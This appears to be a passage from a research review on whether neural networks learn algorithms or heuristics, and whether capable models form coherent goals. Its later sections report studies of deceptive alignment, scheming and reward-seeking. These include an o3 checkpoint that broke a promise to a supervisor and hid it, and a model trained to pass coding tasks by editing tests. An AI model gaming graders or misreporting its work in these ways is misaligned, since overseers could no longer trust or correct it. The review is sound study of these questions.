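To copy a string whose symbols are all unique, such as "a c d b", a model can find the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it. This doesn't work for "a b a a", where the first a is followed by b and the second by another a, so the model needs to know its exact position. Models copied longer strings when the symbols were unique, but not when they repeated. Like copying with repeats, addition and parity lacked a short program until hints, reversed digits or a scratchpad made one possible.

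The conjecture predicts how trained models behave, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not claim that the models contain the program's steps. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not be easy to learn, because a large network with random weights starts with a chaotic mixture of computations. RASP-L also lacks a full formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task.

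Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They use a language called C-RASP, whose programs count earlier tokens of a certain kind and compare the counts. These programs can use positions only to look at nearby tokens or to follow a repeating pattern. If such a program solves a task, then an idealised learner that keeps its weights simple and fits every input up to length $n/2$ will also be right on every input up to length $n$, once $n$ is large enough.

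Deciding whether a string contains more a's than b's fits this framework because the program only has to compare two counts, but adding two numbers does not. Suppose one person sees the first half of the input and has to tell a second person everything needed to finish the task. For the comparison, two counts are enough, and their length in bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For addition, the first person has to pass on the whole first number, which takes about 3,300 bits if it has 1,000 digits. Huang and colleagues prove that the solutions covered by their theorem can pass on only a logarithmic amount of information.

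They tested the theory by training transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the rest. The failures included deciding whether the last letter other than e is b, which is trivial for people. They chose training settings that worked well at lengths up to 100, so only the test on 101 to 150 tokens was fully new.

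*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account its authors know of. But the theory assumes perfect learning and does not specify how long the training inputs must be. Yang and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with two layers of counting. Two programs can give the same outputs on all short inputs and first differ on an extremely long one. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient length exists but can grow exponentially with the size of the program. In the worst case, then, even a perfect score at every tested length does not show that a network has learned the intended procedure.

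### How much the designer supplies

Most of the remedies build part of the algorithm into the task. Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling mark which digits belong together, and reversing the answer sets the order in which the model produces the columns. The model still has to learn to add two digits and a carry, and to apply that rule at every position. Success with these aids is evidence that a transformer can learn a local step and reuse it, but not that it would discover column addition from sums written the ordinary way.

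In sorting, Abacus embeddings help transformers with longer numbers but not with longer lists. McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. Compared with FIRE, Abacus embeddings raised accuracy from 55% to 69% on numbers of up to 30 digits but lowered it from 21% to 10% on lists of up to 30 numbers. Labelling the digits helps a model compare longer numbers, but it doesn't give the model a procedure for sorting more of them.

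Looped transformers leave more to training. The designer decides how many times to repeat a step, but the model has to learn the step from final answers alone. A scratchpad usually provides more structure, because the training examples show each intermediate state. Training a model on its own answers provides the least structure, but it still depends on a schedule that raises the difficulty slowly, and the clearest results used numbers with their digits reversed.

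McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings work alongside rotary encoding and FIRE, but did not test them on ordinary text. Language models normally receive numbers in the usual order and without column labels, so a model that fails on a long sum may lack a general carry rule, or it may have one and apply it to the wrong digits. Researchers could tell which by fine-tuning the model on short sums with column labels, then testing it on longer sums with hard carries.

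## Does writing out the steps give a model an algorithm?

A model that writes out a *chain of thought* produces a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Each new token takes another forward pass, which can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. The model can therefore carry out in text a procedure with too many steps for a single pass, which has a fixed number of layers.

Suppose a model is adding 226 and 68 and has already written the last digit, 4, and the carry, 1. To write the next digit, it only has to work out 2 + 6 + 1. Column addition has 200 such cases, so narrow rules that handle each of them reliably could add very long numbers. The model also needs rules for finding the next pair of digits and for stopping, but these can be narrow too. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works similarly, with a fixed table of simple rules and a tape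 that stores its results. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) draws this comparison for an ideal, error-free transformer, which would need unlimited numerical precision and as many written steps as the task requires.

A model can therefore use a bag of heuristics within each forward pass and still carry out an algorithm across many passes. Whether this works depends on how reliable each step is and whether the model uses what it has written.

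### How errors add up

If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a task of 100 steps has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of containing no mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps $H$ at which the chance of a perfect run falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of one step. For an even chance of success, 99% accuracy allows 69 steps, 99.9% allows 693 and 99.99% allows 6,931. An improvement that is barely noticeable on one step can make a model reliable on tasks ten times as long.

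Checking each step changes the calculation even more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. The researchers asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If the right answer has only one competitor, it wins with probability

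$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

The table applies this formula to a model that is right 99% of the time on a single attempt.

| Lead required | Wrong steps | 100 steps without error | 1,048,575 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first answer wins) | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | Practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 99% |

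The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without error, and relatively small models with no special training in reasoning were enough. However, much of the procedure was outside the model. A surrounding program divided the task into single moves, passed the state of the puzzle from one call to the next and counted the votes. Voting also removes only errors that vary between attempts, so it can't correct a heuristic that gives the same wrong answer every time.

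In practice, errors also depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models were given the plan and all the facts, so they only had to carry out the steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and this happened in larger models too.

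Models trained to reason at length did not have this weakness and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100.

### Matching fragments or following steps

The debate about what written reasoning achieves began with models weaker than today's. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The model solved nearly all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every intermediate step.

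The researchers then drew each calculation as a graph that linked every intermediate value to the values it came from. The graph fragments the model used in correct answers were more common in the training data than those it used in wrong answers. They concluded that transformers match fragments of solutions they have seen and combine them, without learning a general method.

Failure on larger problems is weak evidence for this conclusion, because unfamiliar positions can also cause it. The types of error are more informative. Many wrong values came from a correct operation on an earlier wrong value, as would happen if a model made a mistake and then followed the right steps. But when the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a combination missing from its training data, 82.3% of its correct answers came after at least one wrong step, so the written calculation cannot fully explain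 those answers.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made a similar case about models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. These models solved small Towers of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point they also began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

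Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was faulty. In another of its puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but models still lost points for failing to do it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. When asked for a program instead, several models wrote one that solves the 15-disk puzzle, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Those models could state a general procedure, but a computer would have to execute it.

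In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the river puzzle to fewer than six pairs but defended their main result. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the output reached any length limit. A constant error rate of around 2% per move would produce failures this early without a collapse of reasoning. However, a constant rate less easily explains why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

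Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, which suggests that output length doesn't fully explain the failures. In the river puzzle, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. One pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time, so the solution repeats a simple step for almost 200 moves. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

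Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation for sudden drops in accuracy that doesn't involve a loss of reasoning. They tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts, and found that independent errors fitted the results poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long text until they push the model towards a wrong token. If the error can go in two main directions, their formula for accuracy becomes

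$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task and $r$ measures the noise. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two lengths, a much gentler decline. A steep drop can therefore come from a model that follows the same procedure throughout. The good fit does not prove that attention is the cause, since a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

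Models can also fail by choosing the wrong method. For *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote more than 3,000 new problems, each requiring one of 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale solved 92% of the problems that need methods such as recursion or a search through all possibilities, but only 49% of those that need methods such as dynamic programming, which builds the best overall solution from stored solutions to smaller, overlapping problems. Models sometimes abandoned a correct approach partway through.

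Sun and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that rewards solutions without teaching the idea behind an algorithm. But their benchmark compares finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the problems. They also classified the errors in the models' written reasoning, but that text does not show how a model computes each step.

The models tested in this debate all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show what newer models can do. Even a flawless written solution would reveal little about what happens in a single pass through the model. The model could run a compact procedure in each pass, or it could use narrow rules to suggest promising steps and remove the bad suggestions in later reasoning. Researchers still have to look inside the model to tell which it did.

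### When the answer bypasses the written steps

A model can write correct steps that have no influence on its answer, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku described column addition but added in another way. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) produced this effect in small transformers in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained three-layer models on arithmetic modulo 97, with one written step between the problem and the answer. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, and the answer is 96, because −1 equals 96 modulo 97.

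To test whether a model uses the written step, the researchers changed it before the model answered. If 18 becomes 30, a model that reasons *stepwise* answers 11, because 30 − 19 = 11. A *skip-step* model still answers 96, which it calculates directly from the original problem.

The method a model learned depended on errors in its training data. The researchers replaced numbers in some problems and some written steps with random ones, but left the final answers unchanged. When they corrupted 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, the model first learned to reason step by step. With more training, it became uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and it finally learned to ignore the step. This reduced the loss because the problem was more often correct than the step. When they corrupted 10% of the problems and 1% of the steps, the model kept relying on the written step.

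The models reasoned stepwise when the training data was uncorrupted, even though either method would have fitted it perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because getting the answer from the written step takes one operation, while getting it from the original problem takes two. When the original problem was more complicated, it took more errors in the steps before the models began to skip them. These were tiny models trained only to predict the next token, so the experiment does not show how often large reasoning models skip steps. It does show that further training can leave a model writing out reasoning that its answer no longer depends on.

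### Carries inside the model and on the page

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for both kinds of procedure in how the language model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The model has public checkpoints from each stage of its later training: fine-tuning on example responses, then training on preferences between responses, and finally reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

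Probes could partly read the carries from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. They correctly identified whether a column receives a carry in 71% of cases after fine-tuning and 74% after reinforcement learning, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer.

Dalton then tried to change the carry, using pairs of sums where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the full predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs after fine-tuning and 12.5% after reinforcement learning, even though each swap replaced about half the dimensions of the model's activity. Activation patching on eight neighbouring tokens did not produce the predicted answer in any of another 64 pairs. The model may still use a carry that is spread over more tokens or layers, but these experiments provide no reliable evidence of one.

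The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton prevented the model from attending to certain lines of its reasoning while it continued a sum. Blocking only the line that applies a carry changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random line. In the reinforcement-learned checkpoint, blocking both that line and the one before it, where the model works out the carry, changed the digit more often than blocking a random pair of lines. The model can apparently recover a carry from nearby text if one mention is missing. However, blocking both lines also disrupted other digits, so the lost carry may not be the only cause.

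Dalton also gave each checkpoint reasoning text written by other checkpoints. On 77 sums of four or six digits, every checkpoint was more accurate with text from the reinforcement-learned checkpoint than with text from the two earlier ones. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved what the model writes more than how it uses the text. Dalton found the same difference in another test on 100 sums of two or four digits, but in that test both checkpoints did best with no text.

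| Reasoning supplied | Fine-tuned checkpoint | Reinforcement-learned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| Written by the fine-tuned checkpoint | 89% | 91% |
| Written by the reinforcement-learned checkpoint | 96% | 95% |

For ten of these sums, the fine-tuned checkpoint had written reasoning that led to a wrong answer, although both checkpoints could solve the sums without written reasoning. Given that reasoning, the fine-tuned checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning repeated it seven times and answered correctly the other three times.

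## Would a model built from heuristics have coherent goals?

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI argue that a capable system will probably have goals. They reason that a system that does well at many tasks probably contains a general method for finding good actions. Such a method needs a standard for what counts as good, and a system that applies the same standard everywhere has a goal. That goal may differ from the one the developers intended, because training only checks results. If capable networks are bags of heuristics, the first step of this argument could be wrong, since a network might do well at many tasks without a general method.

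*Coherence of goals* is the degree to which a system's choices across situations fit one stable set of goals. A chess program's goals are very coherent, because every move is meant to help it win. A person who saves money all week and gambles it away on Saturday has less coherent goals.

### The case for a learned optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the argument that a trained network could have a single goal in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. The network it produces could also be an optimizer, in which case they call it a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective could differ from the loss and still produce good behaviour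 on the training data.

Training with a bias towards simple solutions might favour search, because a short program that generates chess moves, predicts the resulting positions and compares them can replace an enormous list of responses to individual positions. Weight decay similarly favours the Clock algorithm over memorised sums.

The other reason is variety. Suppose training can make a total improvement of $P$, and the network has to handle $N$ kinds of situation. If training spends $x$ on building a search procedure and the rest on rules for particular situations, the performance in each situation is

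$$\frac{P-x}{N} + f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is how much the search procedure helps. Take $P = 100$ and a procedure that costs 50 and adds 20 everywhere. With two kinds of situation, rules alone give 50 in each, and building the procedure gives 25 + 20 = 45. With ten kinds, rules alone give 10 and the procedure gives 5 + 20 = 25. The more varied the tasks, the more a general method pays.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce an optimizer. Search takes many steps every time it runs, whereas a rule learned during training gives its answer at once. This matters for transformers because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to generate and compare options.

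"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents *deceptive alignment* as the most worrying outcome. In this scenario, a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective, then pursues that objective later. This requires an objective that stays the same across many situations, including ones the system hasn't encountered. A system without such an objective could still do harm, but it couldn't follow this strategy.

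### Many drives in place of one

Turner and Pope argue in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but does not by itself give the learner the aim of getting more reward. A toddler who enjoys juice might first learn to grab juice that is within reach. Later, the same drive influences plans, such as going to the kitchen to get juice. Turner and Pope call a group of computations like this a *shard*. Each shard is active mainly in situations like those that formed it. In their theory, an adult's values consist of many shards, which make different plans more or less likely.

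Shard theory predicts that an AI model would have several drives whose strength depends on context. A drive to write working code might be strong in a programming task and nearly absent in a conversation about grief. These drives, called shards, are larger than the heuristics models use for arithmetic, because a shard can favour an outcome and use the model's ability to plan.

The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that entire neural networks consist of heuristics, which it defines as simple, local functions that people can understand, such as lookups or logical operations. It also suggests, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and combining them in new ways could be enough for human-level AI and beyond. The essay predicts that models will be very useful in some respects and incoherent in others. It says shard theory is more likely if the hypothesis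 is true, but that a strong claim would need more concrete findings.

This use of "heuristic" is much broader than the one in the arithmetic studies. In the essay, later heuristics can use the results of earlier ones, so the 200 facts of column addition, linked by carries, would also count as a bag of heuristics. The essay concedes that almost anything fits the hypothesis if the bag can be large enough. It defends a narrower claim that people will be able to understand the resulting explanations, but simple parts don't guarantee this, because a computer is complex even though it is built from billions of simple logic gates. A testable version would need limits, for example on how many earlier heuristics each one may depend on.

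The essay also quotes Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the efficiency theory of grokking, who takes a position between the two. Shah expected heuristics to become more general as AI systems grow more powerful, but he did not expect them, even then, to divide neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure.

### Why arithmetic settles neither view

A model built from unrelated heuristics can still make consistent choices. Suppose each heuristic adds points to an option, and the model picks the option with the highest total. As long as an option's points don't depend on the alternatives, the model can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A also outscores C. Its choices would look as if they came from a single set of preferences, even though no part of the model contains one.

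A small change to how the rules combine removes this guarantee. Suppose three rules rank the options differently, and a majority decides between each pair.

| Rule | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If three rules choose by majority vote, their combined choices can be circular even when each rule is consistent. For example, rules 1 and 3 might rank A above B, rules 1 and 2 rank B above C, and rules 2 and 3 rank C above A. Language models add up logits, much as a points system adds up the points each rule gives an option, but attention lets one option in a prompt affect the score of another. Knowing that a model contains many rules therefore isn't enough to predict whether its choices will be consistent.

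A unified procedure can also serve aims that conflict. The Manhattan taxi network uses one map of the city for every ride, but the prompt sets the destination. The same 28 neurons help Llama add numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and they don't bias it towards any particular answer. A planning procedure could be just as general and receive a different aim from each prompt, or from whichever drive is active.

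Training data also constrain a model's goals less than they constrain its arithmetic. Every sum has one right answer, and a large enough set of sums rules out most wrong methods, but many different aims can lead to the same good behaviour during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level instead. Studying how cleanly the agent computes its moves would not show whether it was trying to reach the coin or just to run right.

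### How rules could become parts of a search

A search has to propose actions, predict their results, score those results and keep the best. Narrow rules can do each of these jobs. In KataGo, for example, the neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions for the search. KataGo is a strong optimizer that always plays to win, but it keeps the weaknesses of its parts, such as the one against rings of stones.

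Language models can do something similar in a chain of thought, by suggesting steps and then judging them. It is harder to establish whether networks also search within a forward pass. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* mentions research on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network seems to use information about future moves. The essay leaves open whether the network looks ahead in general or has learned rules for common sequences of moves. It also points to signs of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

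Search can give a model coherent goals only if the model scores results by the same standard across tasks. A model could search skilfully but use one standard for code and another for conversation. Reinforcement learning might push it towards a shared standard, because this training rewards the model's own attempts in many environments.

An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how such pressure works. In its basic form,

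$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if an attempt shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and bars mark averages. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about how its work will be graded. If reinforcement is proportional to success, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, then $\bar w$ is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.016. One round of selection then raises the trait's share by about 3 percentage points, to 23%.

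*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. The reward depended on response quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that no response showed could not spread, however useful. Training can therefore give a model drives that did not contribute to the reward, but it can only select among drives that already appear in the model's behaviour.

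*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more detailed framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The reasoning resembles the 2019 argument about search. If a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets up to 1,000 chances to be useful. With 1,000 environments, that trick gets at most ten chances, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets 10,000.

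*Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. In that model, enough variety in training could make reasoning about reward dominate by the end, even when it was very rare at the start.

Seeking reward is not the only strategy that works everywhere, though. Trying to do what the developers intend would also work in every environment whose grader scores that behaviour correctly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, with no special advantage over the others, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Training in varied environments may also fail to produce a single strategy. According to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, training that switches between objectives can produce generalists, models that behave differently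 in each environment they recognise, or strategies that keep changing. The outcome depends on how easily a model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure it is under to share circuits between them.

### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

Højmark and colleagues looked for such a general strategy in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores the model's answers. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

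They did so by fine-tuning copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers measured how often each copy used the first style, then subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's. A model that follows the grader shows a large positive difference, and a model that ignores both the grader and users shows no difference.

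They repeated this for three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law). This took 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. Across 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew during training. Preferences between the other three changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience to the documents probably doesn't explain the growth.

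The researchers then used the same method on honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. The documents said that the grader rewarded either task completion or honesty, and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
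|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader from the documents.

A further experiment distinguishes a narrow rule from a broader drive. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on coding problems where it learned to pass by editing the tests. When its documents described a different grader, this model shifted towards that grader's preferred way of writing lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A model that had learned only "edit the test file" would have no reason to change how it writes lists, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

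This is good evidence that one disposition can affect several kinds of behaviour. It's weaker evidence of a single goal, because the increase during o3's training was clear in only two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, and suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. They studied one training run and mostly short tasks. The method also had trouble with one of the three models they built to check it, which was supposed to please users but leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests.

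*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was the first attempt to find the effect in another model. It applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it shows that reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

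### Are models' mistakes consistent?

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to compare two ways in which AI could fail. They gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. One that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4, but only the first makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for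 the first model and 1 for the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In all of them, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain this rise. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, errors were much more inconsistent in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

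Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The larger models were still more accurate overall. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when a model improves. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 8 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

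One experiment tested the idea of a learned optimizer more directly by training transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

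Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data only weakly support this conclusion. A model that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question may guess differently each time, which is little evidence of what its aims are. The tasks also had clear targets that matched what the researchers wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, capable models could pursue it consistently, and that this bias would dominate as the other errors shrink. The o3 results suggest that such cases can occur.

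Inconsistency can also be reduced. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't repeat an action in the real world and take the average, but it can compare several plans before it acts. A system that compared plans this way might pursue a mistaken aim more steadily than the model inside it would on its own.

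### Are models' preferences consistent?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported growing coherence in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a sum of money or some event in the world. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a single value, or utility. In their formula, the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

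$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma$ is how much that utility varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, with a probability below 1% in the largest. When the researchers asked more open questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues took these results as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow.

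Critics question whether such answers reveal stable values. A model forced to choose between two outcomes can't say that they are equally good or that the question makes no sense. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to survey questions about values were unstable when the question format changed. Better models may also be more consistent simply because they understand the outcomes better and have learned from text how people usually rank them.

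Even if the answers are stable, they don't show that a model contains a single objective. A bag of rules that adds points to each outcome would also fit the formula well and have no circular preferences. A model may also say it prefers an outcome without being willing to work towards it over many steps.

The two studies can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues estimated preferences from many answers, which averages out much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model can have a consistent average preference and still act erratically at times. Larger models may well become more consistent in what they favour before they become reliable at achieving it, as the transformers that imitated an optimizer did.

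### When good behaviour carries over

If a model had one set of aims, changing them in one kind of situation should change its behaviour in others, but if it had many separate drives, developers might have to train each one. Two Anthropic publications from 2026 give evidence for both possibilities.

Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some training carries over to very different situations. They trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

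A narrow rule would produce the last result, while the success of the advice training suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms in different situations. What a model learns therefore depends on the examples as well as on the network, as it does in tasks with graphs and sorted lists. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

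Brown and Young (2026) also studied this question in simpler agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one influence on the agents' behavior in those environments. If this also holds for language models, the feature that stands out most in training could affect a model's behavior more than the one its developers had in mind.

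A general drive can interfere with alignment training too. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model trained to be honest might only learn that graders reward honesty in the situations used in training. It would then pass tests that resemble its training but behave differently when no grader seemed to be present. So when good behaviour fails to carry over to new situations, the cause could be many separate drives or a single undesirable one, such as reward-seeking.

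### What scattered drives would mean for safety

*Scheming* means hiding one's aims to pursue them later. A model that schemes over weeks has to keep the same aim across many tasks without revealing it in any of them. If its drives change with the context, it may undo in one task what it began in another, and a plan that needs every step to succeed will often fail. On this reading, evidence that models rely on heuristics and make inconsistent errors is reassuring, because it makes the most dangerous form of deceptive alignment less likely.

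The protection is limited, because a model can do much harm with far less coherence. Within a single episode, the late o3 checkpoint made a promise, broke it and did not tell the supervisor. A drive that is active only in programming tasks could still matter a great deal if companies use the model mainly for programming. If models can write down their plans and reread them later, a stable aim could persist in the text even when the drives inside the model vary.

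Scattered drives also make a model harder to test. Good behaviour in a wide range of situations is some evidence of how a model with one aim will behave in the next, but a new situation may activate an untested drive in a model with many, or a combination of drives that never occurred together in training. Similarly, the sorting networks that failed on lists of consecutive numbers had shown no sign of this weakness on ordinary lists of the same length.

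Good values also require coherence. For example, developers want a model to be honest in every context, including those they can't check. A model too fragmented to pursue a hidden goal may also be too fragmented to be honest that consistently.

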